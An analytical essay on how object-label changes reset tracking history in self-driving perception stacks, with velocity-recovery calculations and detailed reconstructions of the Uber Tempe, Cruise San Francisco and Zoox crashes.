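Switching the label in every frame would do less harm, because the original bicycle track would get a match in every other frame and never miss twice in a row. Smoothing that removes only one-frame errors therefore leaves the more damaging flicker.

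### Three faults with similar symptoms

A label change can cause three faults. In the first, a new identity, the tracker fails to match the relabelled detection to the existing track and starts another. The old positions may still be in memory, but nothing connects them to the new track. The tracker in *Factor Graph based 3D Multi-Object Tracking in Point Clouds* (Pöschmann, Pfeifer and Protzel, 2020) starts each new track with zero velocity and, when running live, withholds it until it has a set number of consecutive detections.

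A change of label can also restart the velocity estimate. The tracker matches the detection correctly and keeps the object's identity number, but starts a new filter, perhaps because the new class has a different motion model. An engineer who looked only at the identity number would see one unbroken track.

In the remaining fault, withheld history, the tracker keeps the object's identity and velocity estimate, but a later stage doesn't use its earlier positions. The Tempe crash fits this best, although the NTSB's reports do not establish whether the tracker kept its own velocity estimate through every label change.

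All three can make the system predict that a walking person will stand still, but they need different repairs. A better matching rule would keep an object from being given a new identity, but it would not have helped in Herzberg's case, because her track did not break.

They also differ in how easily tests can detect them. Tracking benchmarks usually count identity switches, where the track attached to a real object changes. This count includes cases where the object gets a new identity but misses restarted velocity and withheld history, because the object keeps the same track number throughout. A tracker could therefore get a perfect identity score while the forecasting stage received nothing useful about motion.

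### How long it takes to recover a velocity

After a restart, the software has to estimate velocity from new positions. If it fits a straight line through N evenly spaced positions, each with an independent error of typical size s, and the interval between them is d, the typical error in the velocity is

(s/d) × √(12 / (N(N² − 1))).

The velocity error falls quickly because each extra position helps average out noise and lengthens the period over which the object has moved. The table uses the earlier example's error of 0.2 metres and interval of 0.1 seconds. Its last column multiplies the velocity error by three seconds to show the effect on a forecast.

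| Positions | Time covered | Velocity error | Resulting error after 3 seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.1 s | 2.8 m/s | 8.5 m |
| 3 | 0.2 s | 1.4 m/s | 4.2 m |
| 5 | 0.4 s | 0.63 m/s | 1.9 m |
| 10 | 0.9 s | 0.22 m/s | 0.7 m |

If the woman walks at 1.4 metres per second, a speed estimated from three positions has an error as large as her actual speed. With five positions, the error is about half her speed, which is enough to suggest that she is moving. With ten, the software can predict roughly where in a lane she will be three seconds later. A Kalman filter weights the positions differently from a straight-line fit, and if it starts from zero velocity, its speed estimates will at first be biased towards zero.

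One restart therefore causes a delay of less than a second. Repeated restarts cause a much longer delay, because the label can change again before the software has collected enough positions. Let p be the probability that the label changes between one frame and the next, and let n be the number of transitions without a label change that the software needs. Ten positions with the same label require nine such transitions.

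To complete a run of n, the software must first complete a run of n − 1 and then see one more transition, which sends it back to the start with probability p. If Eₙ is the expected number of transitions, then Eₙ = Eₙ₋₁ + 1 + pEₙ. Starting from E₀ = 0, this gives

Eₙ = ((1 − p)⁻ⁿ − 1) / p.

At ten frames per second, the expected waits are:

| Chance of a label change per frame | Wait for 5 positions | Wait for 10 positions |
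|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.4 s | 0.9 s |
| 0.02 | 0.4 s | 1.0 s |
| 0.1 | 0.5 s | 1.6 s |
| 0.2 | 0.7 s | 3.2 s |
| 0.3 | 1.1 s | 7.9 s |

The software can also lose the history as soon as it has collected it. If the label changes from one position to the next with probability p, the chance that the last ten positions all have the same label is (1 − p)⁹. That is 39% when p is 0.1 and 4% when p is 0.3.

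Few published measurements give p for road users. *Beyond Benchmarks* measured it for traffic signs, where the label changed from one observation to the next 2.23% of the time. That fell to 0.69% when the software locked a label and required sustained, more confident evidence to replace it. In both cases, the software had already smoothed the labels by voting over recent frames, so the classifier's raw output probably changed more often. *Understanding Temporal Semantic Stability in Open-Vocabulary UAV Perception through Metric 3D Fusion* (2026) found that about 26% of corresponding pixels in drone video changed label between sampled frames, after correction for the camera's movement. This is not an estimate of p, because an object can keep one overall label while many of its pixels change label.

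The Tempe log allows a rough estimate of how often the label changed for one difficult object. For the period from 5.2 to 1.2 seconds before impact, it lists four label changes at definite times and "several" others. If "several" means three or four, and the lidar reported ten times per second, the system changed Herzberg's label in roughly one transition out of five. At that rate, the table gives an expected wait of 3.2 seconds for ten positions.

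These calculations assume that a label change is equally likely at every transition and independent of other changes. Real changes tend to cluster. In the roadside tests by Schäfer and colleagues, the software labelled their reference car correctly in 99.6% of frames, and the errors came as the car entered the sensor's view, while its estimated size was still settling. Herzberg's label changed repeatedly between two periods of about a second in which it stayed the same. An average rate can therefore make a system look safer than it is. At 2% per frame, resets hardly matter for a typical object, but one object may go through many changes in the few seconds when the car needs to predict that object's path.

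The formula also assumes that a reset is permanent. A tracker would recover sooner if it resumed the old track when the former label returned, as the *QDTrack* tracker did for the pickup truck.

### What breaks tracks in practice

Pang and colleagues sorted every identity switch their tracker made on the Waymo data into two groups. In a wrong association, a track moves from one object to another. In an early termination, the track ends while the object is still there, and a new track later takes over. Early termination caused 95% of the switches for vehicles and 91% for pedestrians, often because the object returned few lidar points or something blocked the view.

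The researchers then added another round of matching, in which a low-scoring box could keep an existing track from ending. This reduced early terminations by 86% for vehicles and 70% for pedestrians. Early termination still accounted for 88% of the remaining switches for vehicles and 72% for pedestrians, mostly because an object had been hidden for a long time or had left the sensors' view and come back.

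*Immortal Tracker* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2021) reports an even more lopsided result for another tracker, CenterPoint. Of its 2,891 identity switches for vehicles, 2,890 were early terminations. The paper's own tracker never deletes a track and keeps predicting where an unseen object should be. It made 114 switches on the same data, so predicted position was enough to reconnect most of the broken tracks.

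Neither result shows how many tracks broke because of a label change. Under within-class matching, a label change ends a track the same way a missed detection does, so "early termination" doesn't distinguish between them. The Waymo data also has only three classes for these objects (vehicle, pedestrian and cyclist), so a switch from car to truck would not count as a label change.

In *ALBIREO*, Taherin, Cano and colleagues (2026) use the term "detector flicker" for a brief miss that occurs when a visible object's detection score falls below the threshold. Partial occlusion, lighting, motion blur or a change in apparent size can cause this. They tested three detectors on 200 dashcam clips. In 56 to 61% of the frames where a detector ran, at least one confirmed object had no matching detection and their software filled the gap with a predicted box.

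That percentage counts frames, so one missing object in a busy street is enough for a frame to count, and some of the missing objects may really have been hidden. Filling these gaps for up to two consecutive detector runs still raised the detection score substantially, from 0.577 to 0.617 on a scale from 0 to 1. Gaps of five or eight frames were too long to fill this way because the predicted boxes became out of date and accuracy fell. Taherin and colleagues did not count label changes separately.

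The evidence on how common label errors are is thin and somewhat inconsistent. *Quasi-Dense Similarity Learning for Multiple Object Tracking* calls a wrong category a "less frequent" problem than missed objects and false alarms. Two years later, *QDTrack* presented the relabelled pickup truck as one of the method's two most common failures, along with a bus almost completely hidden by pedestrians. Neither paper gives a count of these failures.

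In a test reported in the 2020 paper, perfect detections raised the tracker's score for consistent identities, averaged over eight classes, by 38 points to 88.8%. Perfect matching with the ordinary detections raised it by only 4.3 points. This is good evidence that detection limited the tracker more than matching did. But perfect detections remove missed objects and false alarms, and presumably wrong labels too, so the test cannot separate their effects.

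Other studies leave the same gap. *Breaking Smooth-Motion Assumptions* (2026), a benchmark of drone video, attributes lost identities mainly to long occlusions and drastic viewpoint changes, and does not list label changes as a cause. *Occlusion-Aware Multi-Object Tracking via Expected Probability of Detection* (2025) separates errors on hidden objects from errors on visible ones and counts identity switches separately, but tracks only pedestrians. *Multi-Object Tracking Consistently Improves Wildlife Inference* (2026) acknowledges that its accuracy measures do not capture label flicker and proposes a label flip rate for future work.

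None of these studies separately counts the tracks broken by label changes, occlusion and missed detections. These causes can also overlap, as when the cyclist's bicycle was hidden and the label changed from "rider" to "pedestrian". Label changes demonstrably break tracks in systems that match only within a class, but how often this happens on the road is unknown.

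## How the label decides the forecast and the moment of braking

Even if the system keeps an object's track when its label changes, the forecast can still be wrong, because most prediction software uses the label as well as the object's motion. The label is useful because a car cannot move sideways and a pedestrian can turn on the spot, so two objects with the same position and velocity may go on to move very differently. Problems arise when the software uses the label in place of the measured motion instead of combining the two.

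### What the label adds

Older designs, including Uber's, rely on hand-written rules that assign each label a goal or a kind of motion. Engineers can easily check these rules, and they are right for most correctly labeled objects. But the rules influence the forecast most when the software has little motion data, as it does just after a history reset.

Learned predictors, which are neural networks trained on recorded traffic, have no written goals. Engineers can either train a separate network for each class or give a single network the class as an extra input, typically a row of numbers with a 1 for the reported class and a 0 for each of the others. *Trajectory prediction for heterogeneous agents* (2025) adapted existing methods to use class labels and found that they generally predicted better than versions without labels. Removing labels from prediction would therefore probably make it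 less accurate.

When the forecasting network takes the class as an extra input, a label change alters only that input. The forecast may jump, but the network still has the past positions that show how the object moved. When each class has its own network, a label change passes the object to a different network. If that network builds up its memory frame by frame, it has no memory of the object until the software feeds it the stored positions. Skipping that step resets the history, even though nobody wrote a rule to discard it.

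*Heterogeneous-Agent Trajectory Forecasting Incorporating Class Uncertainty* (2021) shows two such label changes in public driving data from the ride-hailing company Lyft. In one, a car in the middle of an intersection, about 20 metres from the recording vehicle, is misclassified as a pedestrian. In the other, a pedestrian waiting to cross the street, less than 10 metres away, is misclassified as a car. A predictor that used the second label would forecast the pedestrian's movement as if it were a stopped car's.

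### Why neither Tempe forecast crossed the car's path

As Herzberg's label changed, the forecast alternated between "stationary", which gave her no velocity, and "along the left lane", which gave her forward velocity but no sideways velocity. Almost all of her real movement was sideways, so both forecasts omitted it, and any average of the two would have too.

The software kept updating her position, but each static forecast predicted that she would stay at the latest one. Because both forecasts placed her outside the car's lane, the planner had no predicted conflict to respond to, however often the software switched between them.

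A forecast based on her own movement would instead have put her in the car's path. She had just entered the left lane 3.9 seconds before impact, and crossed its 4.1 metres at about 1.7 metres per second. At that pace, she would travel 6.6 metres in 3.9 seconds and be about 2.5 metres inside the car's lane when the car arrived. The forecast would still have put her in the car's path if the software had underestimated her speed by 0.5 metres per second.

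### What short histories do to learned predictors

Zhou, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Recover to Predict*, measured how much accuracy a predictor loses when it receives less history. They tested DeMo, a leading network that predicts six possible paths for an object, on Argoverse 2, a public collection of 250,000 driving recordings from six US cities. Each recording provides five seconds of history, at ten positions per second, and six seconds of future movement to predict. The table gives DeMo's final error, which is the distance in metres between the object's real position after six seconds and the position predicted by the best of the six paths.

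| History available | DeMo trained on 5 s | DeMo retrained for each length | DeMo with the researchers' method |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 s | 1.28 | 1.28 | 1.14 |
| 3 s | 1.31 | 1.29 | 1.14 |
| 2 s | 1.36 | 1.30 | 1.16 |
| 1 s | 1.53 | 1.32 | 1.18 |

Cutting the history to one second raised the original network's error by 20%. Retraining the network on the shorter history removed most of that increase, so much of the loss came from giving it less history than it had trained on. The researchers' own method trains a network to fill in the missing history in stages, one second at a time. With one second of history, this network did better than the original did with five, partly because the method also extracts more training examples from each recording.

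A history reset is a harsher test than the short histories in the table, which look fairly harmless. The shortest of those has ten positions, while a predictor may have only two or three just after a reset. Argoverse 2 also supplies speeds and headings that its creators smoothed offline, and predictors commonly use these as inputs. A network that loses the older positions can therefore still receive an accurate velocity, which a car that has just restarted a track does not have. When Zhou and colleagues cut the history from two seconds to half a second on Argoverse 1, an older dataset, DeMo's final error after three seconds rose by 26%.

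The averages also mainly describe cars. *Learned versus Kinematic Trajectory Prediction under Reduced Observation Frequency* (2026) counts 22,932 vehicles, 1,589 pedestrians and 463 cyclists and motorcyclists among the objects to predict in the Argoverse 2 test set. About three-quarters of these objects were travelling straight ahead. A predictor could do badly on people who cross in the middle of a block and still get a good average score.

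Pedestrian histories are often incomplete. *ObsBridge* (2026) found gaps in 2,494 of the 2,920 pedestrian histories in the EgoTraj-TBD dataset. For pedestrians visible in only one to three of the eight past frames, its method of correcting and filling in the observations reduced the average error from 0.69 to 0.64 metres.

*TaPD* (2026) reconstructs the missing past positions. Given one second of Argoverse 2 history, the best of its six reconstructions was off by an average of 0.38 metres, compared with 0.10 metres when it had four seconds. The method increased DeMo's computing time from about 24 milliseconds to between 81 and 89. The extra time may be worthwhile for an object that has just come into view, since the car has no earlier measurements of it. It would make less sense after a history reset, because the software would be estimating positions that the car had already measured.

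### What wrong histories do

Errors in the remaining positions can do more harm than missing positions. In *Mind the Noise*, Salehi, Lusvarghi and colleagues (2026) added random errors to the Argoverse 2 recordings and tested a related network, DeMo++, on them. They simulated small errors in the car's own sensing and larger ones in positions that other vehicles report by radio. With a typical error of 0.1 metres in the radio-reported positions, the error at the end of the best of six predicted paths rose from 1.12 to 1.48 metres. With a typical error of 2 metres, it reached 3.29 metres.

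The 0.1-metre errors thus raised DeMo++'s error by about a third, a larger increase than DeMo showed when Zhou and colleagues removed four of its five seconds of history. The comparison is rough because the networks differ, but the result makes sense, since independent errors of 0.1 metres in positions a tenth of a second apart typically create a false velocity of 1.4 metres per second, which is walking speed.

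Trabelsi, Beveridge and Blanchard (2021), in *Motion Prediction Performance Analysis for Autonomous Driving Systems*, tested what happens when tracks contain the wrong object. They trained three networks on 1,118 hours of Lyft data to predict five seconds ahead from one second of history. One network received a map-like picture that showed where all objects had been but not which past position belonged to which object. The other two also received tracks.

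With perfect tracks, the two networks that used tracks had average errors of 1.33 and 1.35 metres, compared with 1.38 metres for the network that did not. The researchers then replaced the perfect tracks with the output of the tracker by Chiu and colleagues, described in the previous section. The errors of the two track-based networks rose to 1.48 and 1.49 metres, higher than that of the network without tracks.

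In another test, the researchers randomly swapped the identities of objects. The network without tracks did best of the three once the chance of a swap exceeded 0.8% per track. At 1%, single-frame swaps raised the error of one track-based network from 1.35 to 1.49 metres. If this means that one track in a hundred had a swap, the error in the affected forecasts must have grown by about 14 metres on average. That is possible because a swap can insert a position tens of metres away into an object's track, making the object appear to move extremely fast.

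These results support discarding a history when there is good evidence that the tracker has confused two objects, but not because of a label change. The network without tracks still had every object's past positions in its picture, so it was missing identities rather than history. It had more trouble in crowded scenes than the other two did with perfect tracks. All three networks performed equally well on slow or stationary objects, so the differences come mainly from faster traffic and provide little evidence about pedestrians.

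More recently, in *Uncertainty-Aware Trajectory Forecasting from Imperfect Tracking*, Da Silva Martins, Petrovic and colleagues (2026) tested pedestrian predictors on real tracker output from two collections of surveillance video. They gave their predictor each past position with an estimate of its uncertainty, which grows when the detector gives a low score or when several detections could belong to the same track. They also trained the predictor on tracks with realistic errors, using a second network that had seen the clean tracks to guide it.

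For a predictor called MART, this reduced the final error from 1.32 to 0.77 metres in one collection and from 1.98 to 0.70 metres in the other, compared with training on clean tracks. Applying a Kalman filter to the tracks first helped much less, giving errors of 1.20 and 1.48 metres.

The predictors trained on clean tracks could also be badly overconfident. One of them, VISTA, drew regions that should have contained the person 95% of the time but did so only 26% of the time. The new training raised this to 86%, with regions nearly ten times as large. Overconfidence is dangerous because it leads a planner to overestimate the safety of an empty path. The study covered noisy and ambiguous tracks but not missing observations or completed identity switches, so it does not measure the effect of resets. Still, it shows that software can treat old positions as less certain without discarding them.

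Average errors probably understate the danger. *From Roadside Sensing to Risk-Informed Safety Control* (2026) notes that identity switches and partial tracks tend to cluster where road users are negotiating who goes first, which is when forecasts matter most. Benchmarks rarely capture this, and the standard ones test a single split between history and future in each recording, according to *SHARP* (2026). The survey *Trends in Motion Prediction Toward Deployable and Generalizable Autonomy* (2025) calls for a benchmark with realistic conditions, including detection and tracking errors. None of these studies changed an object's label partway through its track and measured the effect on the forecast.

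### Whether joint training removes the problem

Some newer systems learn to turn sensor data into forecasts, or even into the car's own driving plan, without separate modules. *Motion Forecasting for Autonomous Vehicles* (2025), a survey, describes this kind of forecasting as a single function from raw sensor data to future paths. In *Forecasting from LiDAR via Future Object Detection*, Peri, Luiten and colleagues (2022) built a network that uses lidar data to predict where objects will be, then works backwards to where each one started. It was more accurate overall than the modular and end-to-end systems they compared it with, and they concluded that the role of explicit tracking needed rethinking.

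Such a network can learn to behave as if it discarded an object's history after a label change, even though it has no rule for doing so. If nearly every bicycle in the training data travels along a lane, the network may learn the same expectation that Uber's engineers wrote down. When a partial view makes the woman look like a cyclist in one frame and an unknown object in the next, the network's internal description of her can change, and so can its forecast for her. A network that receives only one second of sensor data also cannot use anything that happened earlier, whatever the object looks like.

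Joint training also makes such a fault harder to find. *Li-ViP3D++* reports that supporters of modular designs value being able to trace an error to a particular module, though it adds that these designs have no proven practical way to stop errors accumulating across modules. The Tempe investigation depended on that traceability, because the log recorded when a forecast had no tracking history. A jointly trained system might produce the same wrong forecast without any record of why.

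The closest experiment is only loosely related, because it tested general-purpose models that give text answers to questions about images, and did not examine whether they kept track of individual objects. In *Probing the Reliability of Driving VLMs*, Chang, Wang and colleagues (2026) asked these models what a driving scene would look like up to 12 seconds later. GPT-4o, by now an old model, chose the right answer 76% of the time, but only 66% when it had to choose correctly every time the researchers reshuffled the options. The models that understood images best were not always the best at predicting what would happen next.

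### How a planner builds up caution

Planners usually wait before braking hard when a forecast shows a collision. A planner may require a measure of risk, such as the predicted time until two paths meet, to stay past a threshold for several frames, and may then wait again before it brakes hard. These steps prevent false alarms but delay braking.

Suppose a system wrongly predicts a collision in 1% of frames. At ten frames per second, a planner that reacted to every prediction would brake needlessly about once every ten seconds. If it required three such frames in a row, and the errors were independent, it would brake needlessly about once every 28 hours. Waiting for the two extra frames would delay braking by only 0.2 seconds, or 4 metres at 45 mph. But Da Silva Martins and colleagues point out that tracking errors tend to persist from one moment to the next, so requiring a few frames in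 a row removes fewer false alarms than it would if errors were independent.

Needless hard braking can cause a rear-end crash. If two cars travel at the same speed and brake to a stop in the same way, the gap between them must be at least their speed multiplied by the second driver's reaction time. At 45 mph, a driver who takes 1.5 seconds to react needs a gap of 30 metres, so one following at 20 metres will hit the car in front.

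The NTSB reported that in the 18 months before the Tempe crash, Uber's test cars were involved in 37 crashes and other incidents while driving themselves, and that another vehicle hit them from behind in 25 of these. Being hit from behind was therefore a realistic danger, but the NTSB doesn't give the causes, so these figures don't show that Uber's cars had braked needlessly.

The filters become a problem when the software stores their progress under a label or a track identity. In the tracking algorithm of *Towards Robust Human Trajectory Prediction in Raw Videos* (2021), every track has a counter for the frames since its last match, and a new track's counter starts at zero. If a planner keeps its count of dangerous frames in the same kind of record, that count also starts at zero for a new track. If the planner requires several dangerous frames under the same label, a change of label can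 also restart the count while the track continues.

This delay adds to the time needed to recover a velocity. Suppose the software needs five positions to detect that the woman is crossing, and the planner needs five dangerous frames in a row. The fifth position produces the first dangerous frame, so the system needs nine consecutive positions under one label. That takes 0.8 seconds if the label is stable. If the label has a 20% chance of changing at each frame and every change resets both the history and the count, the formula from the previous section gives an expected wait of 2.5 seconds. At 30%, the wait is 5.4 seconds.

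The Tempe log does not show whether Uber's software had this fault. The label stayed "bicycle" throughout the one-second braking delay, so there was no label change that could have restarted the delay.

### The braking budget in Tempe

Uber's limits on deceleration (7 metres per second squared) and jerk (5 metres per second cubed) determine the last moment the car could have started braking and still stopped before reaching Herzberg.

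At 45 mph, the car travelled 20.1 metres per second. In the 1.4 seconds that the braking needed to reach full strength, the car would have covered

20.1 × 1.4 − (5 × 1.4³) / 6 = 25.9 metres

and slowed by 5 × 1.4² / 2 = 4.9 metres per second, to 15.2. Stopping from there at full strength takes another 15.2² / (2 × 7) = 16.5 metres. The total is about 42 metres.

At a steady 45 mph, a car covers 42 metres in 2.1 seconds. The Uber car had begun to slow slightly for its turn, so it took about 2.2 seconds to cover the last 42 metres to the point of impact, based on the speeds in the log.

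The label began alternating between "vehicle" and "other" 3.8 seconds before impact, when the car was more than 70 metres away and had 1.6 seconds left to start braking in time to stop. When the alternation ended, 2.7 seconds before impact, half a second of that margin remained. If the system had forecast at any point in that period that Herzberg would cross, the car would have had enough time to stop. The system detected the danger only 1.2 seconds before impact, one second too late, when the car was about 22 metres away and needed about 40 metres to stop.

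The deadline fell during the one second when the label was stable. By 2.2 seconds before impact, the software had called Herzberg a bicycle for 0.4 seconds and was predicting that she would ride along the left lane. The alternating labels had used up most of the available time, but the wrong forecast at the deadline also depended on the lane-following goal. If the lidar reported ten times a second and the software counted only positions since the last label change, it had about five positions to weigh against that goal. If it had kept every position since the lidar first detected her, it would have had about 30.

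Uber defined an emergency using the same limits on braking, so a plan to stop the car counted as ordinary driving if the system made it before the deadline, and braking could start at once. The same plan made even slightly after the deadline counted as an emergency and triggered the one-second delay. If the system had recognized the danger 2 seconds before impact and stopping had been the only way to avoid a collision, it would have waited until 1 second before impact. By then, it could no longer have avoided the collision within its limits and would only have slowed the car gradually.

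But the car did not necessarily have to stop to avoid hitting Herzberg, because slowing down would have delayed its arrival and given her more time to leave its path. The next table shows how much more time she would have had if the car had travelled at a steady 45 mph and then braked within Uber's limits, without the one-second delay. It assumes that she kept walking at 1.7 metres per second.

| Braking starts before the original impact | Speed at the impact point | Delay in arrival | Extra distance she walks |
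|---|---|---|---|
| 2.1 s | 3 mph | 1.3 s | 2.1 m |
| 2.0 s | 12 mph | 0.8 s | 1.3 m |
| 1.8 s | 21 mph | 0.4 s | 0.8 m |
| 1.5 s | 29 mph | 0.2 s | 0.3 m |

If she needed one more metre to get clear, the car would have had to start braking about 1.9 seconds before impact. Under Uber's limits, it could therefore have started braking only a few tenths of a second later if it needed to slow down rather than stop. Braking from 1.2 seconds before impact would have given her less than a tenth of a second more, enough to move about 15 centimetres. Even if earlier braking did not prevent the collision, it would have made it less severe.

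The budget depends heavily on the limits that Uber chose. With the jerk limit of 20 metres per second cubed that Uber adopted after the crash, the car stops from 45 mph in 32 metres instead of 42, so it can start braking half a second later. At the average deceleration of 0.92 g that police measured for the same car on that road, it could have stopped from 43 mph in about 21 metres, ignoring the time the brakes take to respond. Roughly that distance remained when Uber's system recognized the danger. Volvo's simulated system, which usually avoided Herzberg, began braking only 0.2 seconds before Uber's system recognized the danger.

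## Other robotaxi crashes and which of them show the same fault

The Tempe log directly links the loss of an object's history to changes in its label. The public records of five later cases describe no such link, but in two of them a car lost track of a person who was falling or lying close to it. The more serious of the two happened in San Francisco on October 2, 2023, when a driverless car belonging to Cruise, General Motors' robotaxi subsidiary, hit a pedestrian, stopped, and then dragged her about 20 feet.

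Cruise (2024) released two investigations it had commissioned, one by the law firm Quinn Emanuel into its dealings with regulators and one by the engineering consultancy Exponent into the car's behaviour. *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (Koopman, 2024), a critical study from Carnegie Mellon University, merges their timelines. Cruise redacted much of Exponent's report, and Koopman advises readers to assume that both reports are as favourable to the company as possible.

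### How the Cruise car lost the pedestrian

The Cruise car was waiting at a red light with a human-driven Nissan on its left. After the light turned green, a woman began to cross on the far side of the intersection, against a "Do Not Walk" signal. She walked through the Cruise car's lane and stopped in the Nissan's lane, where oncoming traffic blocked her way. The Nissan hit her and threw her in front of the Cruise car.

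The times in the table are relative to the moment the Cruise car hit her.

| Seconds | The pedestrian | The Cruise car |
|---|---|---|
| −38.3 | Walks towards the intersection | Detects her, labels her a pedestrian and starts a track |
| −7.9 to −5.3 | Enters the crosswalk and crosses the car's lane | Accelerates from about 5.5 to 13.5 mph |
| −4.8 | Is in the Nissan's lane | Makes forecasts for her and the Nissan that are consistent with a collision |
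| −2.9 | The Nissan hits her at 21.7 mph | Still tracks her as a pedestrian; travels at 17.6 mph |
| −2.0 | Is on the Nissan's hood or roof | Drops her track; tracking and classification are intermittent from about this point |
| −1.17 | Separates from the Nissan | Is accelerating gently |
| −0.78 | Lands in the car's lane, 21.5 feet ahead | Does not brake |
| −0.3 | Lies in the car's lane | Labels her correctly for the last time |
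| −0.25 | Lies in the car's lane | Brakes and steers for "occupied space" ahead |
| 0 | The front bumper hits her | Is travelling at 18.6 mph; judges the collision to be a side impact |
| 1.78 | Is under the car | Stops |
| 1.83 | Is under the car | Moves off to pull over, dragging her |
| 8.8 | Is under the car | Comes to rest |

For more than 35 seconds, the system labeled the woman correctly and kept her under one track number, whereas in Tempe the label had changed almost from the start. Both the label and the track then failed within about a second of the Nissan hitting her. Exponent reports that the system kept detecting an unknown object but did not track it accurately.

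Her label therefore seems to have changed at least some of the time, but the change may not have broken the track. The Nissan was carrying her on its hood and roof, which altered her outline and placed her against another object. Either effect could have caused errors in the tracker and the classifier at the same time. Neither Exponent's summary nor Koopman's timeline explains why the system dropped the track or shows whether it recovered her old track number when it briefly recognized her again.

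### Whether the lost track delayed braking

According to Exponent, the car could have avoided the woman completely if it had requested braking at least 0.78 seconds before impact, which is when she landed in its lane. It requested braking about half a second later than that and had slowed by only 0.5 mph when it hit her.

At the speeds in the timeline, the Cruise car was roughly 24 metres from the point of impact when the Nissan hit the pedestrian, and 16 metres away when the tracker dropped her. Exponent's calculation implies that the car needed only about 6.5 metres to stop, including the delay in the brakes. Yet Exponent concluded that the collision might not have been avoidable even if the system had reacted to the Nissan hitting her. That is hard to reconcile with the stopping distance, unless the system would have taken about two seconds to react. Cruise's blog post summarizing the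 findings described the collision as unavoidable and did not list the intermittent tracking among its causes.

However, preserving her track might not have made the car brake sooner. The system still had her track for 0.9 seconds after the Nissan hit her, and the car held its speed during that time. Before the impact, the system's forecasts for her and the Nissan had been consistent with a collision, but the planner considered only whether either would enter the car's path and had no response to a collision in the next lane.

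The San Francisco woman's earlier motion was also a poor guide to where she would go, because the Nissan abruptly changed her speed and direction. Herzberg's old positions in Tempe predicted her new ones because she kept walking. The useful part of the San Francisco woman's history was that she had been a few feet away and a car had just hit her. A planner could have slowed down on that basis without predicting where she would land.

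The lost track could have mattered most in the last 0.78 seconds. A continuous track would have shown a person entering the car's lane and might have triggered braking up to half a second earlier. Exponent states that braking during that interval could have made the impact less severe, but did not calculate by how much. The car did brake for an obstacle it had not reliably labeled, and Koopman counts this among the things that went right.

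### What Cruise's staff thought was reasonable

Cruise's staff argued that nobody could have expected the car to anticipate these events. In answers prepared for NHTSA, they pointed out that the woman had already passed the car's lane, and said it would be unreasonable to expect that the Nissan would speed up and hit her and that she would flip over it into the car's path. After a meeting with California's Department of Motor Vehicles, staff dismissed the idea that the car should have foreseen the Nissan's collision as "unrealistic" and an "insane hypothetical". According to Quinn Emanuel, Kyle Vogt, then Cruise's chief executive, reportedly called the crash an "edge case".

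Exponent's analysis of human drivers partly supports this argument. Drivers typically take two to three seconds to respond to an unexpected hazard at night, and stopping from the car's speed would have taken another 1.1 to 1.2 seconds. A reasonable driver would therefore probably have hit her too. But Exponent also found that some drivers would have noticed the first collision and braked or swerved.

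Koopman objects that Exponent keeps changing the standard it judges the car by. While the woman was crossing the Cruise car's lane, the car accelerated towards her because it predicted that she would be out of the lane before it arrived. Koopman argues that this was inconsistent with a California rule requiring drivers to slow down for pedestrians in crosswalks. Exponent accepts the car's reliance on its forecast at that point, but later compares its late braking with a human's reaction time.

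The staff's argument also covers only part of the failure. It may have been unreasonable to expect the car to predict that the Nissan would hit the woman, or that she would land in front of the car. But once the collision had happened in view of its sensors, the car needed to treat her as still nearby, since it had tracked her for 36 seconds.

### Why the car drove on with her underneath

Cruise's software based its response to a collision partly on where the impact had occurred on the car. It inferred this location from the tracking information available immediately before impact. The woman was lying so close to the car that its lidars could detect only one raised leg, bent towards the next lane. The tracking information therefore placed her beside the car, and the software recorded a side impact although the front bumper had hit her.

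The correct response to a frontal impact would have been an emergency stop. The software instead used its side-impact response, which was to pull over in the outermost lane. The car was already in that lane, but a map error mislabelled the lane's edge, so the software did not classify the position as a suitable place to stop. The car moved off 0.05 seconds after stopping and reached 7.7 mph.

A camera on the left side showed the woman's feet and lower legs throughout. The system briefly detected her legs but neither classified nor tracked them. The car stopped because its left rear wheel was turning differently from the others, which the software treated as a fault in the vehicle. Otherwise, it might have continued for up to 100 feet. Remote operators connected to the car within five seconds of the impact, when it was already pulling over.

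In *Lessons from the Cruise Robotaxi Pedestrian Dragging Mishap*, Koopman (2024) writes that the car in essence forgot a pedestrian whom another vehicle had hit, then forgot that it had just run over a presumed pedestrian. Exponent instead identifies the root cause of the second movement as the car's mistaken judgement that the impact had been on its side, and lists the inaccurate track and the map error as contributing factors.

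Exponent rules out the intermittent label as a cause of the second movement. After a collision, the software treated everything except vehicles and other large objects as a vulnerable road user, such as a pedestrian or cyclist. It therefore responded to an unknown object as it would to a correctly labelled pedestrian. In Tempe, by contrast, the label determined both the forecast and whether the forecast could use the object's history.

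It also makes Koopman's description of the second act of forgetting somewhat imprecise. When the software chose its response, it still treated the collision as a presumed impact with a person, but it lacked her position. Its rules allowed the car to move anyway, on the assumption that a person beside it would not be underneath it.

A quarter of a second before the impact, the system braked because it detected something in front of the car. Exponent's published account doesn't mention the system using this detection to locate the impact. If the software ignored the detection, it discarded the object's history for a reason other than a label change.

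Koopman argues that the car should have needed approval from a remote operator before moving, because its recent records showed that a vehicle had probably hit a pedestrian and that the tracker had then lost her. Waiting would have left the car blocking a lane, and Cruise had already faced heavy criticism for stranded cars that blocked traffic. Koopman suggests this criticism may have influenced the design. But a brief delay would have been a minor problem compared with the risk of dragging someone.

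Cruise recalled 950 systems to repair how its cars responded to collisions with pedestrians who were low on the ground in the car's path. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 23E-086* (2023), the company stated that a car with the new software would have stayed where it was. The filing does not mention the dropped track, so it gives no evidence that Cruise changed how the tracker handled a person hit by another vehicle.

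NHTSA did not settle the question either. It closed its investigation because the recall addressed the behaviour after a collision and Cruise had stopped operating (*ODI Resume*, 2025).

### A fallen rider beside a stationary Zoox

A crash in San Francisco on May 8, 2025, resembles the second part of the Cruise case. An electric scooter rider hit a stationary, unoccupied robotaxi owned by Amazon's subsidiary Zoox and fell to the ground next to it. The robotaxi then began to move but did not touch the rider again. The rider's injuries from the collision were minor.

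In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E037* (2025), Zoox says that a vehicle that was stationary or moving at less than 0.5 metres per second could fail to detect a person lying at certain places immediately beside it. The vehicle might then drive off "without continuing to detect" that person. Zoox calls this a loss of tracking and says it is highly unlikely while the vehicle is moving.

This is good evidence that the system lost a person it should have kept, but the filing does not mention a label change or specify whether the software deleted the track or kept it but let the vehicle move anyway.

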